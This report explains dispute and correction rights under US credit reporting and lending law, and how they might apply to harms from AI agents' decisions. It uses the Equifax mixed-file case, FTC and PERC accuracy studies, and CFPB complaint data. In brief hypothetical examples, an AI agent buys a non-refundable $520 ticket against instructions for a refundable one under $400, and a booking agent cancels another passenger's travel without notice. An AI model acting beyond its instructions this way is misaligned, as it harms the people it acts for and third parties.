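# Dispute and correction rights for people harmed by the decisions of AI agents

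## What are dispute and correction rights, and when would an AI agent's decision call for them?

Dispute and correction rights are legal rights that let a person challenge information or a decision that has harmed them and have it corrected. The best-known ones cover credit reporting. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires lenders to tell people when they have been turned down because of a credit report, and it entitles those people to see their file and have errors investigated. European and UK data protection law gives people related rights over their personal data and some automated decisions. Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly with clerks, stored files and fixed formulas in mind. Companies and individuals have since begun to hand decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent's mistake can deprive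 someone of a job interview or an insurance payout, or leave them paying for the wrong flight.

### A refusal caused by someone else's debts

In 2009 a bank rejected a loan application that Julie Miller had co-signed for her son, citing her poor credit history. She asked for her file from Equifax, a credit bureau, which collects records of people's borrowing and supplies reports on them to lenders. According to McGinty (2013), in *Huge FCRA Verdict Against Equifax Shows Potential Costs*, the file contained a wrong Social Security number, a wrong date of birth, and collection activity on debts she had never incurred. Equifax had merged her record with that of a Julie Miller in another state, who had the same middle initial and age and a Social Security number that matched hers in seven of nine digits.

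Miller wrote to Equifax nine times over two years. Each time she got the same form letter, asking for information she had already sent. Brown (2014), the trial judge in *Miller v. Equifax Information Services LLC*, recorded that Equifax fixed the file only after she sued, and that in the meantime she put off refinancing her home while interest rates were low. A jury awarded Miller $180,000 in compensation and $18.4 million in punitive damages, but Brown cut the punitive damages to $1.62 million. An Equifax vice president had testified that merging two people's files this way was a "reasonable combination" that occurs with "regularity". Testimony from Equifax's expert implied that two to four million Americans had errors in their reports because of mixed files.

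That testimony is from 2013, but bureaus still mix files. In July 2025 a woman in the UK told the bureau Experian that a relative's accounts were appearing on her file. The two shared an address, a surname and a date of birth, and had slightly different first names. Two months later Experian concluded that its system could not separate them, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision on her complaint, *DRN-6141836*.

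Someone in Miller's position needs four things. First, she needs to know that a decision went against her and what it was based on. Miller would have had no reason to write to Equifax if the bank had not mentioned her credit history. Second, she needs to see the data. Third, she needs somebody to check it. US law requires the credit bureau to do this and to change or delete whatever is wrong or unverifiable, a duty that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), the US consumer finance regulator, restated when it sued Experian. Fourth, she needs the outcome undone. Correcting the file does not do this by itself, because Equifax held the file but the bank made the refusal. Miller got the first two quickly, but she got the check only after two years and a lawsuit, and she received money instead of having the refusal undone.

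Contestation means showing that a past decision was wrong so that its outcome can be undone. It differs from recourse, which means finding out what to change before applying again. Recourse would not have helped Miller, who had nothing to change about herself.

Meeting these needs may matter even to people who lose. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) draws on research into procedural justice to argue that people accept adverse decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow, an impartial second look and an effective remedy. But acceptance doesn't show that a decision was correct, because a courteous explanation can reconcile someone to a wrong one.

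### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as searching, messaging, deciding or paying, with little or no human approval of each one. The model is usually a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on large amounts of text. Developers connect it to tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems.

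Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes agents as systems that "sense", "decide and act". It contrasts them with traditional automation, which follows predefined rules, and with chatbots, which mainly generate responses. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists four capabilities that agents tend to have to some extent: taking in varied and messy input, making plans, acting through tools, and learning from or remembering earlier work. The ICO excludes chatbots that aren't connected to outside tools, although some vendors sell these as agents.

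Credit scores are a useful comparison for disputes over an AI agent's decisions. A scoring model is a formula that turns the information in a credit report into a number, usually between 300 and 850. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?* lists the inputs: bill-paying history, unpaid debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, new applications, and any collections, foreclosures or bankruptcies. A person has many scores because lenders use different formulas and the data changes from day to day. But anyone who puts the same data into the same formula gets the same number.

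*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines which actions to take, how many, and in what order as the task runs. Two runs of the same task may therefore follow different steps. Early steps also affect later ones, because their results become part of the later steps' input.

A landlord choosing a tenant might use a scoring model, which produces a number from kinds of information the applicant can find out about beforehand. The landlord might instead ask an AI agent to check whether the applicant is reliable. The agent could then read the application, search the web for the applicant's name, open a news story about an eviction, message a former landlord and draft a refusal. If the story is about a different person with the same name, the mistake carries into every later step. On a second run, the agent might never open the story.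 The ICO warns that finding out why an agent acted as it did may take an intensive investigation of its logs.

A single decision can involve both kinds of system, since an agent can look up a credit score as one of its steps.

### Three situations

Three roles help to sort out who might owe what to whom. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape decisions about people. The affected person is anyone the agent's decision or action harms, whether or not they chose to use the agent.

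The simplest case is when an organisation's agent refuses someone. The ICO gives the example of recruitment, where early agents could write a job description, filter applicants, hold first-round interviews by chatbot and book further interviews. An applicant whom such an agent filters out has applied for a job and not got it, so she at least knows there is a decision to ask about, even if nobody tells her that software made it.

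An AI agent can also flag or suspend a person who has not applied for anything new. The ICO describes AI agents in insurance that could review claim records and flag possible fraud. A flag may harm a claimant gradually, by delaying a payment or prompting closer scrutiny of the next claim, and the claimant may never learn of the flag.

A person's own agent can also make mistakes when it transacts for them. For example, someone asks a shopping agent for a particular laptop within a budget, and the agent buys a different model.

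| Situation | Example | Principal | Deployer | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's agent refuses a person | An employer's agent rejects a job application | The employer | The employer | The applicant |
| An organisation's agent flags or suspends a person | An insurer's agent marks a claim as possible fraud | The insurer | The insurer | The claimant |
| A person's own agent gets a transaction wrong | A shopping agent buys the wrong laptop | The shopper | Nobody in the strict sense; the company that runs the agent service comes closest | The shopper, and sometimes a third party |

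For refusals and flags, the deployer is often not the company that built the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that under UK consumer law, businesses are responsible for an agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even when another company designed or provides the agent. The shopping case is harder to fit into the scheme because the person harmed is also the one who gave the instructions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a booking agent may also cancel the travel of another passenger, who gave no instructions and may receive no notice.

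In March 2026 the CMA reported that businesses were already using agents for work such as customer service and refunds, mostly within narrow bounds and often with a handover to a human. Agents that pay on a shopper's behalf were still rare at the end of the year. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the head of Accenture Song, a marketing and commerce consultancy, said these agents made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and that the share could reach 10% next year. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much smaller figure of about one order in 6,150, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose.

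Orders placed by AI agents have grown steeply from that small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own merchant network, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter sells services to online shops and has an interest in the trend, and the multiple is so large mainly because there were few such orders a year earlier. Still, the orders are large enough that a wrong purchase could hurt the buyer financially.

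### Four kinds of error

An agent can go wrong in at least four ways, and a right to correct data does not help equally with all of them.

The agent may work from wrong facts, as the bank did when it read another woman's debts in Miller's file. A right to correct data suits this case well, because the person can disprove the stored item with documents and the bureau can delete it before the next lender sees it.

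An agent may also have every fact right and draw the wrong inference. A hiring agent might read, correctly, that an applicant was out of work for two years and conclude that she is unreliable, when she was caring for a parent. A right to correct data does little for her, because no entry is false. A US appeals court ruling of 30 July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. A woman had given up her home to her mortgage lender in 2016 to avoid foreclosure, and had received a bankruptcy discharge in 2018. Her credit report listed both events, along with a mortgage balance of $145,952 and a final payment of $67,209 due in December 2055. She argued that this gave a misleading impression of her credit status. The court upheld the dismissal of her claim because she had not alleged a factual inaccuracy, according to the law firm Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage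 debt* (2026). Because she had sued the credit bureau, the court did not have to consider what a lender might wrongly conclude from the report, though she had reason to fear that.

Third, the agent may follow a wrong rule or misapply a right one. The CMA gives the example of a refund agent that does not always take account of a shop's extended returns policy. If the customer's purchase date and receipt were already accurate, correcting data cannot help, and somebody has to apply the proper policy to them. Ordinary software makes similar mistakes. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over credit scores that it misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Because the fault was in the code, a consumer could have checked every debt in her file and found nothing to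 dispute.

Finally, an agent may act outside its instructions. A traveller asks for a refundable ticket under $400, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for $520. The traveller needs the purchase reversed, and a right to correct data would not help because the record of the purchase is accurate.

Real errors will not always fit neatly into one category. The landlord's agent read a true story about someone with the applicant's name and attached it to the applicant, and Equifax made a very similar mistake with Julie Miller. But Equifax's bad match became an entry in a file, so Miller could request the file and point to the error. An agent can make the same match partway through a task and leave the applicant with only a refusal.

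Developers often keep records of what their agents do, but they write much less about how anyone could challenge those actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on agent systems, chosen for their detail on how agents run; 46 were research papers. Traces for monitoring an agent's activity were clearly visible in 37 documents. Two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly showed a way for a user or an affected person to contest one. Shi and DiFranzo could judge only what was public, and a company may have an appeals process it has never described.

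## How does credit reporting law let a person find and correct an error?

US credit reporting law sets out the steps from a notice of refusal to a corrected file. Once a person disputes an item, the credit bureau has 30 days, or sometimes 45, to confirm, correct or delete it. A second law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit. The correction process depends on a company holding a file that the law covers and that the person can ask to see.

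### What counts as a consumer report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Before then, investigators for firms such as Retail Credit Co., which later became Equifax, collected neighbours' gossip and even made up damaging information, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, an overview by the US privacy group EPIC. People had no right to inspect what these firms held on them.

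The Act applies to "consumer reports", which it defines broadly. A consumer report is any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, if its purpose is to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee or as a cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others. These agencies include credit bureaus and companies that screen tenants or check job applicants' backgrounds.

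A company's record of its own dealings with a customer is not a consumer report. For example, a bank that turns down a customer because of its own record of her late payments has not used a consumer report. If the bank sends that record to Equifax, and Equifax passes it to another lender, the record becomes part of a consumer report.

The landlord's AI agent described earlier would probably not produce a consumer report by searching the web on its own landlord's behalf, because no agency is supplying information to a third party. A screening company that ran the same searches and sold the results to landlords probably would. It is less clear whether software suppliers count as consumer reporting agencies. In November 2024 the CFPB took the view that a supplier could be one if its software assembles or evaluates information about workers, according to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory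 Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026). The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with a proposed rule that would have brought many data brokers under the Act. Job applicants have since sued the hiring-software company Eightfold on a similar theory.

Even before anyone complains, the U.S. Code requires an agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" whenever it prepares a report. Because this duty concerns procedures, a wrong entry does not by itself prove a violation. The Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* sets a stricter rule for arrests, lawsuits and other public records that could hurt someone's job prospects. The agency must either tell the person that it is reporting such a record, and to whom, or keep strict procedures to make sure that the record is complete and up to date.

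### The notice and the file

A person's first sign of an error is often the adverse-action notice. Anyone who takes an adverse action that rests even partly on a consumer report must send one. Adverse actions include refusing credit, raising the price of insurance and turning down a job applicant. The notice has to contain:

- the name, address and telephone number of the agency that supplied the report
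- a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it
- any credit score that the lender used, with the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it
- notice of the person's right to a free copy of their report, if they ask within 60 days, and of their right to dispute what is in it.

The statement that the credit bureau cannot explain the decision means that the bureau can only deal with the data. The person has to take questions about the decision to the lender, and the FCRA does not require the lender to answer them.

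The law gives an applicant much less when the lender relied on information from a source other than a credit reporting agency, such as an employer or a former landlord. The lender must tell her that she has 60 days to send a written request for the reasons. If she sends one, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information", but the request does not get her a file or a reinvestigation.

The free report shows the bureau's file as it stands when she asks for it, which may differ from what the lender saw. The FCRA forbids a bureau to stop the lender from showing her its own copy, but it does not require the lender to do so. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of the Act with the CFPB, to study the effects of giving people the same report the lender had relied on. Congress also asked for a study of bureaus' use of partial matches between Social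 Security numbers, the practice that later put another woman's debts in Julie Miller's file.

### The lender's reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) fills part of the gap that the FCRA leaves. It bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, which makes discrimination harder to hide.

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has everything it normally considers. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out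 a principal reason. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name the bankruptcy. If an application passes a scoring model and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

An applicant may still learn little from these reasons. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, and it need not explain why length of residence matters. In one example from the commentary, a lender whose scoring system used "age of automobile" would have to disclose it as a reason, even if the applicant could not see its connection to creditworthiness. Lenders may choose among several ways of identifying which scored factors mattered most, and the choice can affect which reasons an applicant sees.

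Lenders commonly put the ECOA reasons and the FCRA notice in one letter, and the CFPB's sample forms combine them. The letter may therefore contain two similar lists. The first gives the principal reasons for the refusal, and the second gives up to four factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, or five if the number of recent inquiries about her credit is among them. Her score might be lower because her cards are near their limits, while the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan. The CFPB's commentary states that the second list cannot replace the first. It is also not enough for a lender to mention that it used a credit report. If it refused her because the report showed overdue debts, it has to give the overdue debts as a reason.

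That last requirement matters most to someone with an error in her file. She learns where to look from the bureau's name and what to look for from a reason such as "delinquent credit obligations". Applicants for rented homes and bank accounts usually get only the bureau's name. The FCRA has no equivalent of the ECOA's duty to give reasons, and it requires a notice only if the landlord or bank used a consumer report, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, told members of Congress in August.

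### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

In May 2022 and September 2023, the CFPB published circulars on lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI. In the first, it concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for decisions against applicants even if their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the second, it addressed vague reasons, arguing that specific ones matter more when a model uses data from outside the application and the credit file, because applicants may not guess that such data counted against them.

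The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a mass withdrawal of guidance. The National Consumer Law Center maintains that the CFPB was not judging their merits. Kuehn and her co-authors, lawyers at a firm that advises the finance industry, report that the CFPB gave several reasons for dropping its FCRA guidance, including court rulings on the Act's scope and a preference for case-by-case enforcement.

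The circulars interpreted existing duties, which remain in force. The ECOA still requires a statement of reasons, and Regulation B still requires those reasons to be specific. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the commentary, the reasons must still reflect the factors the lender actually used, with no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot tell which factors drove a refusal therefore has no obvious way to comply. But the regulator is no longer publicly committed to reading the rules this way, so a lender may see less risk in testing them.

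The CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026. It took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The CFPB's own summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists three changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that hurt a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, and the commentary on reasons was still in place on 24 August. But an applicant who learns that an odd factor led to her rejection can now do less with that knowledge, because Regulation B no longer supports a claim that the factor hurts people of her race or sex more than others. A second 2026 rule, in force since 30 June, concerns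 data on small-business lending.

### The dispute

A person starts a dispute by telling the credit bureau that an item in her file is inaccurate or incomplete. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to conduct a free "reasonable reinvestigation" within 30 days of receiving the dispute and to consider all the relevant information she sends. If she sends more during those 30 days, the bureau may take up to 15 extra days, unless it finds within the first 30 that the item is wrong or cannot be verified.

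Within five business days, the bureau must also notify the furnisher, the bank or debt collector that supplied the item, and pass on all the relevant information it has received. The statute leaves the format to the two companies, and bureaus use codes to tell furnishers the type of complaint, which can leave out a lot of detail. For example, "This is not my debt, and here is a letter from the phone company naming the man who owes it" may reach the furnisher as a code for accounts that belong to someone else. In its January 2025 suit against Experian, the CFPB alleged that the bureau had sent wrong codes and had failed to pass on all the relevant information people supplied.

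The furnisher must investigate, review what the bureau sent and report back before the bureau's deadline. If it finds the item was wrong, it must also tell every other nationwide bureau to which it supplied the item.

The bureau must then correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. The rule on unverifiable items helps the person because she does not have to prove that a debt isn't hers. If the furnisher has lost its paperwork and nothing else confirms the debt, the bureau must delete the item. The bureau may restore it only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must tell her within five business days of restoring it.

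The bureau must also give her the results within five business days of finishing the reinvestigation, with a copy of the revised report. If she asks how the bureau checked the item, it has 15 days to describe the procedure and name any furnisher it contacted. The bureau can skip several of these steps if it deletes the item within three business days of receiving the dispute and telephones her promptly.

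She can also ask the bureau to notify anyone she names who received a report containing the deleted item in the past two years for employment purposes, or in the past six months for any other purpose. The bureau has to do this only if she asks, and the FCRA does not require a lender that receives the notification to reconsider her application.

If the bureau sides with the furnisher, she can add a short statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write a clear summary. Later reports that contain the item must mark it as disputed and include her statement or a summary of it. However, the debt stays in the file, and a lender can still count it against her.

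A bureau may also end a reinvestigation early if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, which can include a dispute with too little information to investigate. The bureau must write to the person within five business days, give its reasons and list the information it needs. This exception protects bureaus from empty complaints, but it also lets them judge whether a person has sent enough information. Julie Miller received repeated requests for information that she had already supplied.

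### A mistaken debt, from refusal to correction

Suppose Dana applies for a car loan in March 2026. Her credit file contains a $2,300 debt from someone else's phone contract. The table follows her case, counting the day the bureau receives her dispute as the first of the 30 days.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | Dana completes her application, and the lender obtains her credit report | The lender has until 1 April to notify her of its decision |
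| Monday 9 March | The lender refuses and posts a letter that names the bureau, gives her score and lists "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason | |
| Thursday 12 March | The letter arrives, and Dana asks the bureau for her report | She has until 11 May to get it free under this notice |
| Monday 23 March | The bureau receives her dispute | It must notify the debt collector by 27 March and finish by 21 April |
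| Friday 10 April | The bureau receives a letter from the phone company that supports her, and forwards it to the collector | The bureau may now take until 6 May |
| Monday 27 April | The collector reports that it cannot verify the debt as Dana's, and the bureau deletes it | The bureau has until 4 May to send her the results |
| Wednesday 6 May | Dana asks the bureau to notify the lender of the deletion | The lender qualifies because it received her report within the past six months |

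Real disputes often go less smoothly than this example. Everyone here meets the deadlines, but the debt still stays in Dana's file for seven weeks after the refusal. Submitting her best piece of evidence gave the bureau more time to investigate. She also has to apply for the loan again, possibly at a different interest rate, or buy the car some other way.

### Notice before an employer acts

A seven-week wait might be tolerable for a car loan, but an employer with a vacancy will usually have hired someone else by then. Congress therefore required employers to give part of the notice earlier.

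The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report on her. If the employer then intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first give her a copy of it and a description of her rights. It sends the ordinary adverse-action notice after rejecting her. The early notice gives her a chance to point out an error, such as a conviction that belongs to another person, while the employer can still reconsider. She also sees the same report the employer saw, whereas a refused borrower may not see the one the lender used.

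The statute does not set how long the employer must wait between the two steps or require the employer to hold the job open while a bureau spends 30 days on a dispute, so the applicant may have to persuade the employer directly. Software that rejects applicants the moment a background report arrives would defeat the rule by leaving no time between the steps.

There is an exception for truck drivers and some other transport workers who have applied only by post, telephone, computer or similar means. Employers may reject these applicants first and notify them within three business days. EPIC points out that applicants who learn about an error only after the decision may not have time to correct it before losing the job.

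### Who can sue

A person can sue a bureau that fails to reinvestigate properly. If the failure was wilful, she can recover either her actual losses or an amount between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. If it was negligent, she can recover only actual losses and legal costs. The $100 to $1,000 award helps people who cannot put a figure on their harm, but it is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, so punitive damages and legal fees matter more to lawyers deciding whether to take such cases.

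Furnishers are better protected. The U.S. Code forbids them to report information that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is wrong, and in many cases it requires them to investigate disputes people send them directly. Only federal and state officials can enforce those duties. A person can sue a furnisher under the FCRA only for mishandling a dispute that came through a bureau. If Dana had written to the debt collector alone, she could not have sued it under the FCRA for ignoring her. In an FTC case, a court can impose a statutory civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, but it cannot penalise a furnisher for inaccurate reporting unless the furnisher has already defied an order to stop.

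| Duty | Who owes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestigate a dispute and delete or correct errors | Credit bureau | The person and regulators |
| Investigate a dispute that a bureau passes on | Furnisher | The person and regulators |
| Report accurately, and investigate disputes sent directly | Furnisher | Federal and state officials only |
| Provide the report before rejecting a job applicant | Employer | The person and regulators |
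| Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Lender | The applicant and regulators |
| Send the FCRA adverse-action notice | Lender, landlord or other user of a report | Regulators only, according to many courts |

An applicant can claim actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages for a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records that Congress extended the time limit for these suits from two years to five.

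The last row of the table results from the wording of a 2003 amendment. Congress added a rule requiring notice when a lender offers someone worse terms because of a credit report, and it barred private suits over any failure to comply with "this section". Congress may have meant only the new rule, but the section also contains the much older duty to send an adverse-action notice. The National Consumer Law Center reports that many courts read the words literally and apply the bar to both. It adds that landlords often fail to send the adverse-action notice, and that the Federal Reserve counted missing or defective notices among the most common consumer law violations its bank examiners found in 2022. A tenant who never receives the notice may not know that a screening report exists, and in many courts she cannot sue the landlord under the FCRA for failing to send it.

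## How well do credit disputes work in practice?

In the most thorough study of credit report errors, about four in five people who disputed something got at least one change, but fewer than four in ten got everything they disputed resolved. That study is more than a decade old, and its participants had help. Only the credit bureaus know how ordinary disputes end today. The closest public evidence comes from complaints to the CFPB, where two of the three main bureaus granted relief far less often by late 2025 than in 2024.

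### The Federal Trade Commission's study

When Congress amended the FCRA in 2003, it ordered the FTC to study how accurate credit reports are. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) gives the main results. The researchers invited a random sample of people with files at the three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and 1,001 took part. A study associate helped each participant check their reports, usually three, for mistakes. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a mistake that might affect their credit score to dispute it through the ordinary legal process. FICO, which produces a widely used score, calculated what each score would be if the person was right about every mistake. After the disputes ended, the researchers obtained new reports and compared the scores.

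| Outcome | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed by a bureau | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5.2% |

A risk tier is a band of scores that lenders treat alike, so the 52 people in the last row might have qualified for a cheaper car loan. A small score change that moves someone into a different tier can matter more than a larger one that doesn't.

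The bureaus changed every disputed item for 97 of the 262 people, only some items for 109, and none for 56.

The FTC treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, so its count could be too high or too low. Because a bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify, some confirmed errors may have been real debts with missing paperwork. If a bureau wrongly sided with a furnisher, the FTC did not count the error. The FTC could not tell who was right in the rejected disputes, but FICO calculated how much they could have affected credit scores. If the bureaus had accepted every dispute, scores would have changed on 363 reports rather than 211, and would have risen by more than 25 points on 150 reports rather than 62.

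Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, but the FTC compared them with those who did not and expected any resulting bias to be modest. The help participants received is probably a bigger problem for predicting how other people would fare. Someone who reads a credit report alone may miss an error or describe it badly, and so do worse than the participants did.

In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up survey of 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up. Their belief does not prove that the bureaus had erred, but the fact that 37 others changed their minds suggests that participants were not simply stubborn. The FTC also found that deleted information had reappeared for two people, about 1% of those whose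 reports the bureaus had changed.

### A lower estimate from an industry-funded study

A 2011 study of 2,338 people and 3,876 reports by the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a US research group, found fewer errors that mattered than the FTC's study did. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) compared their results with the FTC's in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*. Disputes raised the credit score on 3.1% of reports in the PERC study and 6.6% in the FTC's. They moved the score to a better tier on 0.5% of reports in the PERC study and 2.2% in the FTC's.

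Part of the apparent gap comes from what each study counted. PERC mostly counted reports, while the FTC's best-known figure, 5.2%, is a share of people. If only one of a person's three reports contains a serious error, a count of reports includes one bad report out of three, while a count of people includes that person as affected. Counting people is more useful for judging how many need a right to dispute, because a lender may consult any of the three bureaus. The FTC put the number of Americans with credit files at about 200 million, so 5.2% would be roughly ten million people.

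The studies also differed in how many participants went through with a dispute. Some people in the PERC study found a possible error but never disputed it, so it could not count as confirmed. Turner and colleagues calculated that if those people had disputed with the same success as the rest, the share of reports whose credit scores rose by 25 points or more would have increased from just under 1% to 1.9%, close to the FTC's 2%. In the CFPB publication *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) describes the PERC study as industry-funded and notes that its method probably reduced the number of disputes. PERC (2013) agreed with critics that errors can cause people significant difficulty, but said its aim was to find out how often they do.

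The two studies therefore agree more than readers might expect from their headline numbers. Both found possible mistakes in about a fifth to a quarter of reports and large effects on scores in very few. Turner and colleagues also point out that neither study was designed to test how well bureaus investigate disputes, which press coverage often missed. The FTC used the dispute process to measure errors in credit reports, so it could not use the same results to evaluate the process.

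Errors can also stay in a file for a long time before anyone disputes them. Sandler followed accounts marked as disputed in a sample of about five million credit records. Car loans had been on people's reports for an average of 856 days before the marker appeared, and student loans for 1,026 days. An error may have entered the file later than the account did, so these averages are upper limits on how long errors went undisputed.

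People with markers tended to be younger and have lower credit scores. Among car loans held by residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods, 2.8% had a marker at some point, compared with 0.8% in mostly White ones. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Sandler adjusted for age, credit score and local income. One possible reason is that people with low scores have more errors in their files. Another is that lenders refuse them more often, so they receive more adverse-action notices and check their files more. If the second explanation is right, someone who gets worse terms without a notice could go years without discovering an error.

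### Complaints to the CFPB

Someone whose dispute has failed can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and records how the company closes it. The company may provide money, non-monetary relief such as a change to a credit report, or only an explanation. It may also close the complaint with an administrative response, for example because an unauthorised third party sent it.

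CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) reports that the CFPB received more than 5.6 million complaints from January 2024 to June 2025, of which about 3.9 million concerned the three nationwide bureaus. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that complaints of all kinds rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The number of people complaining is smaller than these totals, because the CFPB's form lets a person name up to four companies in one session and the CFPB sends a separate complaint to each. For example, one wrong debt on three credit reports can produce three complaints.

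The CFPB also found that some replies were identical or nearly identical to those sent to other people, and it charted how much each bureau relied on answers used more than 1,000 times. A stock answer can follow a proper check, but the person learns little from it about what the bureau checked. Companies have 60 days to give a final response to a complaint. TransUnion and Equifax had usually taken about 40 days and Experian nearly 60, but by mid-2025 all three averaged more than 50.

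ProPublica (2026), a US investigative newsroom, analysed how often each bureau closed complaints in the consumer's favour. The three diverged sharply in 2025.

| Bureau | Share of complaints closed with relief | CFPB action over its handling of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Mostly kept pace with the growth in complaints | Under a consent order since January 2025 |
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Defending a lawsuit since January 2025 |
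| TransUnion | Steady for several years, then about half the earlier rate by October 2025 | The CFPB approved a case in July 2024 but never brought it |

ProPublica links the two declines to the weakening of the CFPB. Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025, ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. Under him, it also tried to dismiss most of its staff and dropped enforcement cases. Relief rates had risen to about ten times their 2020 level in the preceding years, when the CFPB was more active.

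The comparison with Equifax supports this explanation. In its settlement, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million, stop relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. The order binds Equifax for five years but does not mention complaints made through the CFPB, so any effect on them would be indirect. Experian fits the explanation less well, because its rate fell sharply while the CFPB was suing it.

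TransUnion told ProPublica that it had changed how it handled complaints from third parties and now sent poorly documented ones to an internal channel. Experian did not answer questions about its decline. Labelling may also account for some of the difference between companies, since the CFPB reported in June 2026 that they had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. Different definitions would not explain Experian's fall from 20% to under 1% unless Experian had also changed its own definition.

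A more favourable figure in the same CFPB announcement is that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Experian granted relief in under 1% of its cases, so Equifax and TransUnion must have provided nearly all of it. A person with the same error at all three bureaus could therefore get it fixed at one and not at another. ProPublica found a Texan in that position, whose complaint about a fraudulent account got relief from Equifax but not from Experian or TransUnion.

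### Why relief on complaints is not the success rate of disputes

Complaints to the CFPB come disproportionately from people whose disputes failed, because a person whose dispute succeeds has no reason to complain. The complaints therefore don't show that Experian rejects 99% of all disputes. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) estimates that tens of millions of people send disputes directly to the credit bureaus each year. ProPublica notes that the outcomes of those disputes are not public.

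The CFPB classed about 52% of the complaints it sent to the bureaus as coming from people who had reported wrong information or a poor investigation and had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Others concerned problems such as improper use of a report or difficulty getting one. Many came from third parties, and some repeated earlier complaints. The company decides whether to record a complaint as closed with relief, which would include deleting an accurate debt but not correctly refusing to delete it.

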